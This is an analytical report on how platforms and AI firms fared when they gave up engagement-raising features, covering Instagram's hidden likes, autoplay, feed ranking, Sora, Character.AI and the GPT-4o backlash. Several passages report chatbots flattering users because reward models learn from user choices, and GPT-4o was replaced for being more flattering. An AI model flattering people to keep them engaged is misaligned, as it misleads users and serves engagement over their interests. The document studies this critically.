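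Users can benefit much sooner than the guarantee requires. In one test, they were ahead after 128 rounds, although the formula required 1,465. In the artificial markets, checking credibility turned the average loss into a gain of 0.048 after 4,096 rounds, though users were still behind after 64, and about a third of them never caught up. In markets built from Amazon's listings of musical instruments, the checks reduced the harm from exaggeration. Users did no better than with their original service when the researchers measured value by how well a product matched the user's interests, but they did better when value was estimated from customer ratings.

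These agents learn the exact value of whatever the user consumes, which is an optimistic assumption for conversations with a chatbot. If an agent judged chatbots by how much people enjoyed talking to them, it would favor flattery for the same reason that a reward model trained on users' choices does. To reward restraint, it would have to check later whether the advice had helped, which would give it far less feedback. At one check a week, 540 checks would take more than ten years.

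## What happened when social platforms gave up features that raised use

The economic models explain why a firm that shows restraint might lose attention or revenue, but the size of the loss has to be measured. Some figures are available because several social platforms have weakened or removed features that kept people using them. Most of the measured losses were small, and some were well under 1% of use. But most of the changes were small too, and the biggest one, which Facebook made in late 2017 and early 2018, didn't last.

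### Hidden like counts

In April 2019, Instagram announced a test that would hide like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wanted to "depressurize" the app, mainly for young people. That November, he promised to make "decisions that hurt the business if they're good for people's well-being", according to a lawsuit that American states brought against Meta, which HackerNoon reposted as *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement*.

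Staff called the plan Project Daisy. According to internal documents, the company also wanted to improve its reputation. The competitive risk was probably modest, since Instagram's rival Snapchat had no public like counts.

The results are public because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reproduces figures from a six-week worldwide A/B test that began in November 2019. The table shows how people with hidden counts differed from people who still saw them, with margins of error in brackets.

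| Measure | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | −0.09% (±0.07) | +0.02% (±0.16) |
| Time on the app | −0.29% (±0.24) | −0.19% (±0.49) |
| Likes | −1.16% (±0.32) | −1.04% (±0.40) |
| Comments | −2.13% (±0.70) | −2.67% (±1.03) |
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | not given |

Time spent fell by about ten seconds in every hour. Teenagers, the group Instagram most wanted to help, liked and commented less but showed no clear change in time spent.

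Revenue fell by more than time spent did. People saw about as many ads in their feeds as before but clicked on 0.9% fewer, so the loss probably came from less effective ads, not from lost attention. One percent of Instagram's 2022 revenue of $51.4 billion is about $500 million. The margin of error is nearly as large as the estimated loss, so the true loss at that scale could range from $50 million to almost $1 billion a year.

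### Whether hiding likes helped anyone

Accounts conflict on whether Daisy improved well-being. The Harvard case study concludes that it improved teenagers' well-being. The documentary project Screenagers quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on leaked documents, as saying that it "didn't improve life for teens". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general measures of well-being.

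The survey that accompanied the A/B test explains most of the disagreement. In its seventh week, about 2,700 younger users in each group answered questions on a five-point scale.

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How connected did you feel to other people? | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| How much did you care about the likes on your posts? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
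| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| Would hidden counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last three are too large for that. So young people thought about likes a little less, and living with hidden counts made them slightly more favorable to hiding them, but they felt no better. The case study's claim of benefits rests largely on the last question, which was about people's opinion of a policy. The leaked findings of no effect concern how people felt overall.

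None of the survey questions in the table measures well-being outside the app. In a separate Facebook test, run only in Australia, the company asked people how good they had felt in the past week. Younger users averaged 3.00 with visible counts and 2.95 with hidden ones, which gives no sign that hiding counts benefited them.

The rest of the Facebook survey is hard to interpret. The case study reports that teenagers saw benefits for themselves, but in its table, younger users with hidden counts averaged lower on that question (2.94 against 3.20, where 5 is the most positive answer). Either the summary is wrong or the scale for that question was reversed.

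Ben Grosser, an artist who makes browser extensions that hide every count on a social network, thinks Instagram designed its test of hiding likes to find nothing. *Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* points out that users still saw follower counts, view counts and the likes on their own posts. This is a fair objection to any claim that counts don't matter, because the test removed only one of them. But Grosser's own evidence comes from people who chose to install an extension and presumably disliked the counts already.

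### How Daisy became a setting

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended hiding likes on Instagram, relying heavily on praise from policymakers, journalists and academics, and called it "a judgment call". They advised against the change on Facebook, where only about 5% of users were teenagers and few people worried about likes.

Instagram planned to launch Daisy, which hid like counts, in March 2020 but didn't. A later internal document discussed blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. In May 2021, Instagram kept like counts visible by default and let people hide them. Mosseri told reporters at a briefing that hiding likes had less effect than expected on people's feelings and their use of Instagram, and that some people loved it while others hated it. Both statements fit the test results. Platformer's account of the briefing doesn't mention revenue.

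The default greatly affected how many people hid like counts. According to a Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, only 0.72% of people hid them when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when they had to opt out. If the revenue loss is proportional to the number of people with hidden counts, the opt-in setting costs less than 0.01% of revenue, while an opt-out version would have cost about 0.35%.

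Massachusetts's lawsuit against Meta describes the episode under the heading "Vetoing 'Project Daisy'" (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2023). Meta has since agreed to disable like counts on teenagers' own posts, among other changes, under a settlement described in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*.

Meta was considering a change that might cost 1% of Instagram's revenue. The evidence that it would make anyone happier was weak, and Meta chose a version that cost almost nothing. Nothing in these documents shows that Meta feared losing users to a rival, and a firm with no competitors might well have made the same choice.

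### Autoplay

Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. In 2020 it let subscribers turn this off, but only through the account settings on its website. Most people watch on a television, so few are likely to come across the setting.

In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers had 38 American Netflix subscribers turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023, while another 38 left it on. They compared both groups' viewing records with those from the previous six months. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17 minutes. The typical gap between one program and the next grew by only 24 seconds, so a brief pause was apparently enough to make some people stop.

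This effect is far larger than any in the Daisy test, but the evidence for it is weaker. The participants were regular viewers who knew which feature they had turned off, and many shared their accounts, so the records also include other people's viewing. The researchers also excluded anyone who had turned autoplay off before, which left out the people who disliked it most.

It isn't clear how many of the 21 minutes people wanted. Participants mostly felt in control of their viewing before the study, and they disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience. The experiment shows that autoplay lengthens sessions, but not whether the impulsive or deliberate self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model chose the extra episodes.

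Netflix sold no advertising in 2020, so an extra 21 minutes of viewing brought in nothing directly, but it still left autoplay on by default. It may have worried that people who watch less are quicker to cancel, or thought that most subscribers liked the feature. Competition could explain the worry about cancellations, but Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video use autoplay in much the same way, so their behavior doesn't show what would happen to a service that gave it up alone.

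YouTube does depend on advertising, and Google partly gave up autoplay there. In August 2021, it announced that autoplay would be off by default for users aged 13 to 17, but it left the default on for adults. The experience with like counts suggests that many teenagers would turn autoplay back on, but that the new default would still affect far more of them than an optional switch would. Any loss was limited to a minority of viewers, and its size can't be determined without a published measure of the effect.

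### Less viral video on Facebook

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over videos and articles from businesses and publishers. Zuckerberg warned that people would probably spend less time on the site. Later that month he told investors that changes in the previous quarter, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or around 5% of all time on Facebook. That was roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

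That figure is often linked to the January announcement, but it covers changes that Facebook had made before then. It is still one of the largest drops in use that any big platform has publicly accepted. Facebook's revenue rose 37% in 2018. Revenue might have grown even faster without the changes, but the drop in use clearly didn't threaten the company.

The benefit to users was small. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new ranking led 0.5% more people to give Facebook the highest satisfaction rating. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

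These results don't prove that the feed had no effect on people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues, many of whom have worked on such systems, found that even large changes to a feed rarely shift broad measures like well-being enough for an experiment to detect. An experiment on individual users also doesn't measure any effect on what publishers and politicians post.

The new ranking moved only partly away from engagement. It gave less weight to passive viewing but more to comments and shares, which are also forms of engagement. Several of the platform experts whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found that heavily shared posts tended to be of low quality, especially those that had passed through long chains of people. Facebook's own analysts found in 2019 that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be in its low-quality category. A 2020 analysis found that users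 rated the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" more often than average.

In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. That is fairly strong evidence that the company thought this part of the 2018 formula had gone wrong. But the quality studies concern engagement in general, so they can't show how much worse the 2018 change made the feed.

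The turn toward friends and family didn't last either. In the Meta monopoly case, the court found that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing posts from friends. Most of the rest went to material from strangers, particularly short videos. TikTok had grown enormously by offering these videos, and Meta responded with Reels.

Of all these cases, this one best supports the view that competition weakens restraint. Facebook showed less viral video when it could do so without much harm to its business, then brought back video from strangers once TikTok was succeeding with it. But people had also moved much of their conversation with friends into private messages, and recommendation systems had improved. Facebook might have brought it back for those reasons even if TikTok had never existed.

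### Fewer notifications

Notifications bring people back to an app. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who felt their Facebook use was harming their lives and out of their control received 27.4% more notifications than others. Notifications may help cause these problems, or these people may just have had more active friends.

Facebook tested sending fewer notifications by limiting some people's to the most relevant ones and following them for more than a year. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that these people at first spent less time on Facebook than a control group, but more time after a year. The paper doesn't give the size of either effect, and its source is an article by Meta's own analysts, written to explain the policy's success.

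A hypothetical example shows how such a reversal could happen. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on an app unprompted and 10 more because of notifications. If the firm drops the least relevant notifications, the 10 minutes fall to 7. But irrelevant notifications also lead people to turn all notifications off. Suppose that each month, 6% of the people who still have notifications on turn them off under the old policy, and 1% under the new one.

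| Months after the change | Minutes a day, old policy | Minutes a day, new policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 37.0 | −7.5% |
| 2 | 38.8 | 36.9 | −5.1% |
| 6 | 36.9 | 36.6 | −0.8% |
| 12 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +4.2% |

A firm that ran a two-week test would see a loss of about 7% and drop the idea, as would a firm with an end-of-quarter target like the one in OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo. Competition could then lead a firm to reject a kind of restraint that would eventually have made up for the loss.

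Instagram seems to have avoided even the early loss. Meta (2022) described a system that sends notifications to the people whose behavior they will change most, instead of the people most likely to click. Someone who would have opened the app anyway may click on a notification, but sending it gains Instagram nothing. Instagram sent far fewer notifications under the new system and saw no decline in engagement. This was hardly a sacrifice, since the notifications it cut had not been benefiting the firm.

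### How often early losses reverse

Two other long experiments had a similar pattern. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of its quality filters for a random group of users. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. The filters for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads had the largest effects.

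Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop for 26 experts, mostly from large platforms, who largely agreed that when a platform gives up a feature, an early loss in use rarely turns into a later gain. They thought that published work exaggerates how common such reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. In 200 experiments at Netflix, results after two weeks led to the same decision as results after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find a single experiment in which a clear gain had turned into a clear loss, or the other way round.

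These figures weaken the case for restraint less than they seem to. Two months would have been too short to reveal the reversal in the notification example. The Netflix and Microsoft figures also cover product changes of every kind, while the workshop found that reversals are more common in changes to content quality and relevance. Those include filters for clickbait and irrelevant notifications, but they don't obviously include hiding like counts or removing autoplay, so a firm that did either would have less reason to expect its lost use to return.

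The workshop also showed that platforms seldom test for long-term effects. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most last two weeks or less. Participants knew of at least seven platforms that had tested a single feature for three months or longer. Teams usually end experiments with very large effects early, so the few long ones provide little evidence about what happens when a platform gives up a feature that greatly raises use.

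### Reminders to stop

A platform can also leave its product alone and advise people to use it less. In March 2023, TikTok announced that users under 18 would have to enter a passcode to continue after 60 minutes in a day. The prompt seems to have had little effect. In TikTok's tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal figures that became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky.

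The same documents indicate that TikTok judged the prompt by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted its documents selectively and out of context. Even so, a loss of 1.5 minutes is only 1.4% of use, which is unsurprising because a teenager can continue just by typing the code.

Reminders can even backfire. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large, unnamed short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. In a randomized experiment, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after it ended.

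Luo and colleagues trace the result to the recommendation system. Before the campaign, the system had rarely shown some users videos of celebrities, so it had little chance to learn that those users liked them. It treated the sleep reminders like any other content, learned of this preference from them, and began recommending more celebrity videos.

Even if the platform sincerely wanted its users to sleep, its recommendation system still optimized for engagement, and the campaign gave it new data. When a firm adds a healthy feature on top of such a system, the system may weaken the feature's effect. A TikTok-style passcode screen is less exposed to this problem because it isn't a video that the system can learn from.

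### A larger sacrifice

Through all these changes, social platforms kept their central engagement feature, which is ranking posts by how likely each user is to click, watch, comment or share. Platforms have tested removing this ranking by giving some users a roughly chronological feed, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the results.

| Platform | Effect of a roughly chronological feed |
|---|---|
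| Facebook, 2018 experiment | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 experiment | 20% less time on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 experiment | 10% less time on average over three months |
| Twitter, experiment begun in 2016 | about 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These losses are many times larger than the one from hiding likes. The loss at Facebook in 2020 is close to the 24% that a restrained firm loses in the two-firm example based on Ichihashi and Kim's model, though that example's numbers were illustrative. Use recovered in the notification experiment but not in the long chronological tests, where the losses persisted for months or years.

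However, the chronological feeds lost some of the ordinary feeds' filtering for quality. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users therefore probably valued some of the lost time, and a platform could give up less of that time by keeping its filters and changing only what it rewards. Cunningham and colleagues think platforms could make more use of surveys that ask people whether a particular post was worth their time.

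### Who paid, and what lasted

Giving up features that raised use sometimes hurt users rather than the firm. Hiding likes made it harder for people to find popular posts, and turning off autoplay inconvenienced viewers who liked it.

| Change | Who bore the cost | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | Instagram, its advertisers, and users who relied on the counts | Only as an option, until the settlement |
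| Autoplay off | Viewers who liked it, and YouTube through lost teenage viewing | As an option on Netflix and a default for teenagers on YouTube |
| Less viral video | Facebook and the makers of the videos | No |
| Fewer notifications | Facebook, at first | Apparently, since use later rose |
| TikTok's time prompt | Hardly anyone | Yes, at least as a visible feature |

No firm in the table lost its market position because it gave up features that raised use. The changes that firms kept voluntarily mostly did little harm to the business, applied to a minority of users, or eventually made up for the losses they caused. Facebook accepted a 5% drop in the time users spent on it for a while, but reversed course when the market changed.

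This is weak evidence about what would happen to a less secure firm. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all had huge numbers of users, whose friends or favorite creators were on the same platform. A small chatbot company that gave up 5% of its use might find it harder to raise money, even if its percentage loss was no larger than theirs.

The A/B tests also don't measure how rivals react. When Instagram hides likes for a random group, a competitor doesn't notice and has no reason to change its own product. In the two-firm example, the restrained firm lost more of the user's evening once its rival responded, and an A/B test would miss that extra loss. The return of video on Facebook suggests that rivals' responses can matter more than the initial loss of use, but they may take years to appear.

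### Which results the public sees

The cases above are a selected sample. Firms choose which measures to test, which to keep and which results to publish, and each choice tends to make restraint look cheaper than it is. Suppose a firm tests ten healthier designs that would cost from 0.5% to 5% of revenue, in steps of 0.5%, and launches only the two that cost 1% or less. Those two cost 0.75% on average, while the average for all ten is 2.75%. An outsider who studied only the launched designs would badly underestimate how much revenue the firm would lose by going further.

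Some proposals never reach users. The Harvard case study cites court documents alleging that Zuckerberg rejected a 2019 plan to disable beauty filters on Instagram, despite support from several senior executives. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports that another filing alleges that Meta, concerned about growth, stalled for years on efforts to keep child predators from contacting minors. Meta disputes the allegations in that filing. If they are accurate, the company expected some forms of restraint to hurt its business much more than hiding likes, but no public experiment shows whether it was right.

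Firms can also suppress findings about harm, which makes restraint look less useful. The same filing alleges that Meta ended a study of its products' effects on mental health after unfavorable results and didn't publish it. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Even documents written for executives may understate a problem. MLex (2026) described a chat in which members of Instagram's teen well-being team complained that company lawyers were "tearing apart some of our strongest slides" before a presentation to Mosseri.

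Leaks and lawsuits correct some of this bias but add another. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, by campaigners against teenage social media use, points readers to a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that became public through whistleblowers or litigation. People who leak documents or sue a company have little reason to choose studies that make it look good. A healthy change that worked well without hurting the business would be less likely to appear in such a collection, although the company could publish that result itself.

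Project Daisy is unusually informative because the leaked material includes full tables. For most of the other cases, outsiders have only a headline number from the firm or a few lines from a lawsuit. Meta's critics have to account for the flat measures of how people felt, and Meta has to explain why it gave so much weight to a loss of about 1% after Mosseri's promise.

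## What happened to AI products that pursued or limited engagement

The social platforms that gave up engaging features were already dominant, so their small losses may not predict what happens in a newer market. The AI market of 2025 and 2026 is a more direct test. OpenAI built a video feed and closed it within seven months, while ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI made it less flattering. But the firms changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much engagement affected either result.

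### Sora's rise and fall

OpenAI launched the Sora app in the United States and Canada on September 30, 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Users typed a description and a few minutes later got a ten-second video, often starring themselves. They could also scroll through a feed of other people's videos. Meta had launched Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, the week before (Fortune, 2025).

Jin and Toonkel (2026) report in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that some OpenAI employees worried an app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand. Altman said Sora would put users' long-term satisfaction ahead of short-term engagement, and that OpenAI would shut it down if it didn't improve their lives. But The Decoder pointed out that the app used the same heavy personalization, emotional triggers and sharing tools as other video apps. Because Sora combined these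 features with a promise of some restraint, its failure is hard to attribute to either pursuing or limiting engagement.

OpenAI's Sora video app at first topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Downloads peaked in November, according to estimates in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*.

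| Month | Sora downloads |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 million |
| October | 2.5 million |
| November | 3.2 million |
| December | 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million |

Few people kept using Sora, which was a worse sign than falling downloads, since downloads usually fall after a big launch. Moore and Moore (2025), in *State of Consumer AI 2025*, cite an estimate that fewer than 8% of users were still using Sora after 30 days, compared with more than 30% for top consumer apps. RCTV puts the figure at 1%. Those who stayed spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora in early December, compared with 90 on TikTok, according to figures quoted by the blogger Dailey. Jin and Toonkel report that Sora had about a million users at its peak and fewer than 500,000 a few months later.

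It was also losing about $1 million a day. That is roughly $2 a day for each of 500,000 users, while Meta's revenue from ads comes to about 18 cents a day per daily user. Even if Sora had made as much from ads as Meta does, it would have covered less than a tenth of the loss. (An opinion piece, PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), says the app cost $15 million a day to run and only ever made $1.4 million. These figures imply a much larger loss than Jin and Toonkel's source gave.)

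OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app went offline on April 26. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the investment never went through. Many Disney executives learned of the decision to close Sora less than an hour before the announcement.

### Why OpenAI gave up on Sora

Altman has given more than one reason for closing Sora. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that he said in April that OpenAI had closed it to avoid building the addictive features that would have made it commercially viable. Wideframe's *What Altman Said on the Mostly Human Podcast* quotes him as saying that the incentives of a video app would have pushed OpenAI toward "decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". He also said he had turned down a plan to put Sora inside ChatGPT because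 it might encourage compulsive use. But Business Today (2026) reports that he also called the closure a "very tough resourcing call".

By July, the emphasis had changed. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of another interview, Altman said the reason was that coding agents mattered more, not that Sora was bad. In the same interview, he said he had studied TikTok while developing Sora and deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) retells the story. He may well have worried about addiction, but that worry didn't necessarily decide what happened to Sora.

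Jin and Toonkel's account supports the resource explanation. OpenAI needed computing power for a new model and for the coding and business products that would run on it. It had fallen behind Anthropic in that market and was preparing to go public. The company at first planned to keep offering video through ChatGPT, but it canceled training of a new video model after working out the cost. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) likewise describes Sora as one of the unprofitable, energy-intensive products that were bound to be cut first.

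OpenAI has since made plans to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. This makes the ethical explanation less convincing, although OpenAI could revive the video model without the feed.

If Altman's first explanation is right, Sora supports the view that firms lose out by limiting engagement, because a video feed without addictive features couldn't cover its costs. But nobody knows whether such features would have saved it. Sora would have needed far more than the 12% to 30% gains in retention that Chai got from its reward models. If 8% of users were still using Sora after a month, a 30% improvement would raise that to just over 10%.

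Competition clearly contributed to Sora's closure, but it pushed OpenAI away from an engagement product. A rival was winning customers with better tools for work, so Sora's computing power was worth more elsewhere. Competition had the same effect on a smaller scale in December 2025, when OpenAI delayed its advertising plans to focus on improving ChatGPT. This pressure should weaken if computing power becomes plentiful.

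Sora failed even though many people watched AI videos. Sherwood News found that four of the ten leading YouTube channels in its ranking for the summer of 2025 consisted entirely of them. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) argues that people mostly watched such videos on Instagram and TikTok, which already had billions of users. RCTV thinks making AI videos never became a habit because people do it for a particular project, not to fill a spare moment. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on how hard OpenAI tried to maximize engagement.

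### Vibes and xAI's companions

Meta put Vibes inside its Meta AI app, where people also chat with its assistant. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added animated companions with provocative personalities to its chatbot, Grok. Moore and Moore give usage estimates for both apps in mid-December 2025.

| App | Daily users | Monthly users | Daily users as a share of monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, including Vibes | 4.2 million | 26.6 million | 16% |
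| Grok, including companions | 9.5 million | 38 million | 25% |

The last column is a common measure of how regularly people use an app. A different firm estimated it at 36% for ChatGPT and 21% for Google's Gemini, so neither a video feed nor animated companions had produced unusually loyal users. Meta AI also had very few users for a company whose other apps reach more than 3 billion people a day.

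Both apps were growing, though. Grok had no standalone app at the start of 2025, so all of its 9.5 million daily users were new. But xAI also released better models, added image and video generation, and built Grok into the social network X. The estimates cover everyone who opened the app, including people who never spoke to a companion. To measure what the companions added, xAI would have to compare similar users with and without access to them.

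Meta AI's growth came mostly from outside the United States, and the estimates don't separate people who watched Vibes from people who asked the assistant a question. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* observed that Vibes was still running when OpenAI announced Sora's closure. Meta can afford to keep a weak product running for longer than most companies can, so Vibes's survival is weak evidence that it is profitable.

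### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, the clearest act of restraint by a companion app. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed the feature in late November and offered other activities, such as interactive stories. The company was facing lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for harm to their children, including the death of a 14-year-old. US senators had also just proposed banning AI companions for minors. Character.AI therefore had strong legal reasons to act, regardless of how it expected the change to affect usage.

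At the time, Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than 10% of them had told it they were minors. If that is accurate, the company directly risked losing at most 2 million users through the ban. Minors could account for a larger share of total use. If they made up 10% of users and spent twice as long on the app as adults, they would account for 18% of the time spent on it. Some minors also lie about their age, so the number of users the ban affects depends on how well the company can identify them.

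The effect on revenue was probably smaller, because teenagers have less money for subscriptions. Moore and Moore still named Character.AI among the consumer AI products that had broken out in December. But December was too soon after the ban to detect a slow decline, and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in Character.AI.

Character.AI's ban applied to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds, so comparing the two groups could help isolate its effect. If use of rival apps rose more among 17-year-olds after November 2025, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much use the ban sent to competitors. The comparison would also show whether the ban reduced teenagers' use of companions or just moved it to less careful firms. Character.AI's total number of users can't isolate the ban's effect, because it also depends on new features, bad publicity and competition from other companion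 apps.

### The backlash over GPT-4o

OpenAI tried a milder kind of restraint in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Many people who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

The protest was loud but probably did not represent many users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people preferred it, because users on the free plan couldn't choose it and subscribers had to switch to it themselves. If subscribers were 5% of users, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Far fewer people used Instagram's hidden like counts when they had to opt in, which suggests that more would have kept GPT-4o if it had remained the default.

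ChatGPT as a whole kept growing, reaching an estimated 800 to 900 million weekly users by December and later passing a billion. So a less flattering default didn't lead to a mass departure, but it may have slowed growth, as the head of ChatGPT evidently feared when he declared "Code Orange" that October.

The growth is also weak evidence that restraint was harmless, because OpenAI soon made ChatGPT friendlier again. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at many tasks, and those improvements could have attracted enough people to hide any losses from its cooler tone. A fair test would vary only the new model's tone, which OpenAI could easily do in an A/B test.

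### The plan for adult content

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. OpenAI missed that date and put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026, around the time it decided to close Sora.

The plan might have won users from Grok and companion apps. ChatGPT's growth to more than a billion weekly users suggests that OpenAI could do without those users, but nobody can say how much revenue it gave up, because the feature hadn't launched.

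Restraint may not have been the reason, either. OpenAI was cutting side projects to focus on coding and business products, and it also had to keep minors out, which is difficult when software has to estimate people's ages. Adult content doesn't have to be designed to maximize engagement. An adult who gets the erotic story they asked for and then leaves hasn't been exploited. A chatbot that pretends to be jealous, however, could be manipulative even if it never says anything explicit.

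### When generated content hurts the platform

Limiting AI content might reduce a platform's engagement or protect it. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) presents a model in which people post so much AI content that the platform's engagement and profit fall.

In the model, each creator can make something to their own taste at a cost, or use an AI generator for free. The generator produces some types of content more often than others, and creators don't bother to correct it. Creators earn more from content that is scarce relative to demand. The number of likes for each type of content is

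*p*^*α* × *q*^(1 − *α*)

where *p* is the share of users who want that type, *q* is the supply of it, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much likes depend on the number of users rather than the supply. Total likes are highest when supply matches demand. A flood of similar pictures adds little, because people have limited attention, while users with less common tastes can't find what they want.

Suppose half of a platform's users want pictures of popular dog breeds and half want rare ones, but the generator draws popular breeds 90% of the time. Let *α* be 0.5, let creators keep 60% of the revenue, and let a handmade picture cost 0.5, where 1 is the revenue per picture when supply matches demand. Before AI, every creator makes pictures by hand and supply matches demand.

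Once the generator arrives, everyone who used to make pictures of popular breeds switches to it. Creators of rare-breed pictures switch too, until the shortage makes handmade ones worth the cost. That happens when

0.9 × (earnings from a rare-breed picture − earnings from a popular one) = 0.5

The 0.9 is there because a creator who uses AI gets a rare-breed picture one time in ten anyway.

| | Before AI | With free AI |
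|---|---|---|
| Pictures made by AI | 0% | 92% |
| Pictures of popular breeds | 50% | 83% |
| Pictures of rare breeds | 50% | 17% |
| Total likes (before AI = 100) | 100 | 94 |

In the model, the platform loses 6% of its engagement and revenue even though the AI pictures are as good as handmade ones. The lost engagement doesn't go to a rival, because the model has only one platform. Limiting AI content would therefore be profitable if the platform could do it cheaply.

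Chaimanowong's remedy is to pay a bonus for any item that earns more than a set amount. This rewards scarce content without requiring the platform to detect AI, which is hard to do reliably. Chaimanowong argues that such a scheme can raise profit. In this example, however, a bonus of 0.05 for each rare-breed picture would raise total likes by a little under 1% but reduce the platform's profit per user from 0.375 to 0.368. The platform would have to pay the bonus on every rare-breed picture, including those made by AI and those that creators would have made by hand anyway.

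The result also depends on a mismatch between what the generator produces and what people want. If it produced both kinds of picture equally often, supply would match demand and the platform would lose nothing. Meta is aiming for such a match with its plan to generate content for each user. So under this model, platforms have a reason to limit generic AI content, but not content optimized for each person's engagement.

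### Labels, filters and exclusion

Labels are the weakest of the several ways platforms can limit AI content, and a platform that uses only labels gives up very little. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, notes that YouTube requires labels on realistic AI videos but says the labels don't limit a video's audience or its ability to earn money. Spotify says that disclosing the use of AI won't lower a song's ranking. Cao concludes that labels inform people but leave the rewards for engagement largely unchanged.

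Deezer, a French music streaming service, goes further by labeling tracks made entirely by AI and keeping them out of its recommendations. It reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, mostly attempts to collect royalties with fake plays.

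These figures suggest Deezer loses little by excluding AI music from recommendations. Even if it removed the tracks, it would lose at most 3% of its streams, and most real listeners would probably play something else. However, the tracks' share of streams is low partly because Deezer doesn't recommend them, so the figure doesn't show how popular they would be on a service that did. Deezer also gets most of its money from subscriptions, so it earns less from a few extra minutes of use than an ad-funded video app would.

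Pinterest, where people collect pictures for ideas, is closer to an ad-funded feed. In October 2025, it let users ask to see fewer AI images in categories such as beauty and home decor. It had 600 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and 619 million in the fourth. The control clearly didn't cause users to leave in large numbers, but it was optional, so it may have affected only a small minority of them. Pinterest had been growing at a similar rate before the change and would probably have grown without it.

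Both companies were also responding to complaints that AI material made their services worse. If the complaints were right, filtering was ordinary quality control, and we can't infer from its success what happens when a firm gives up something that users find hard to resist.

### Why ChatGPT lost market share

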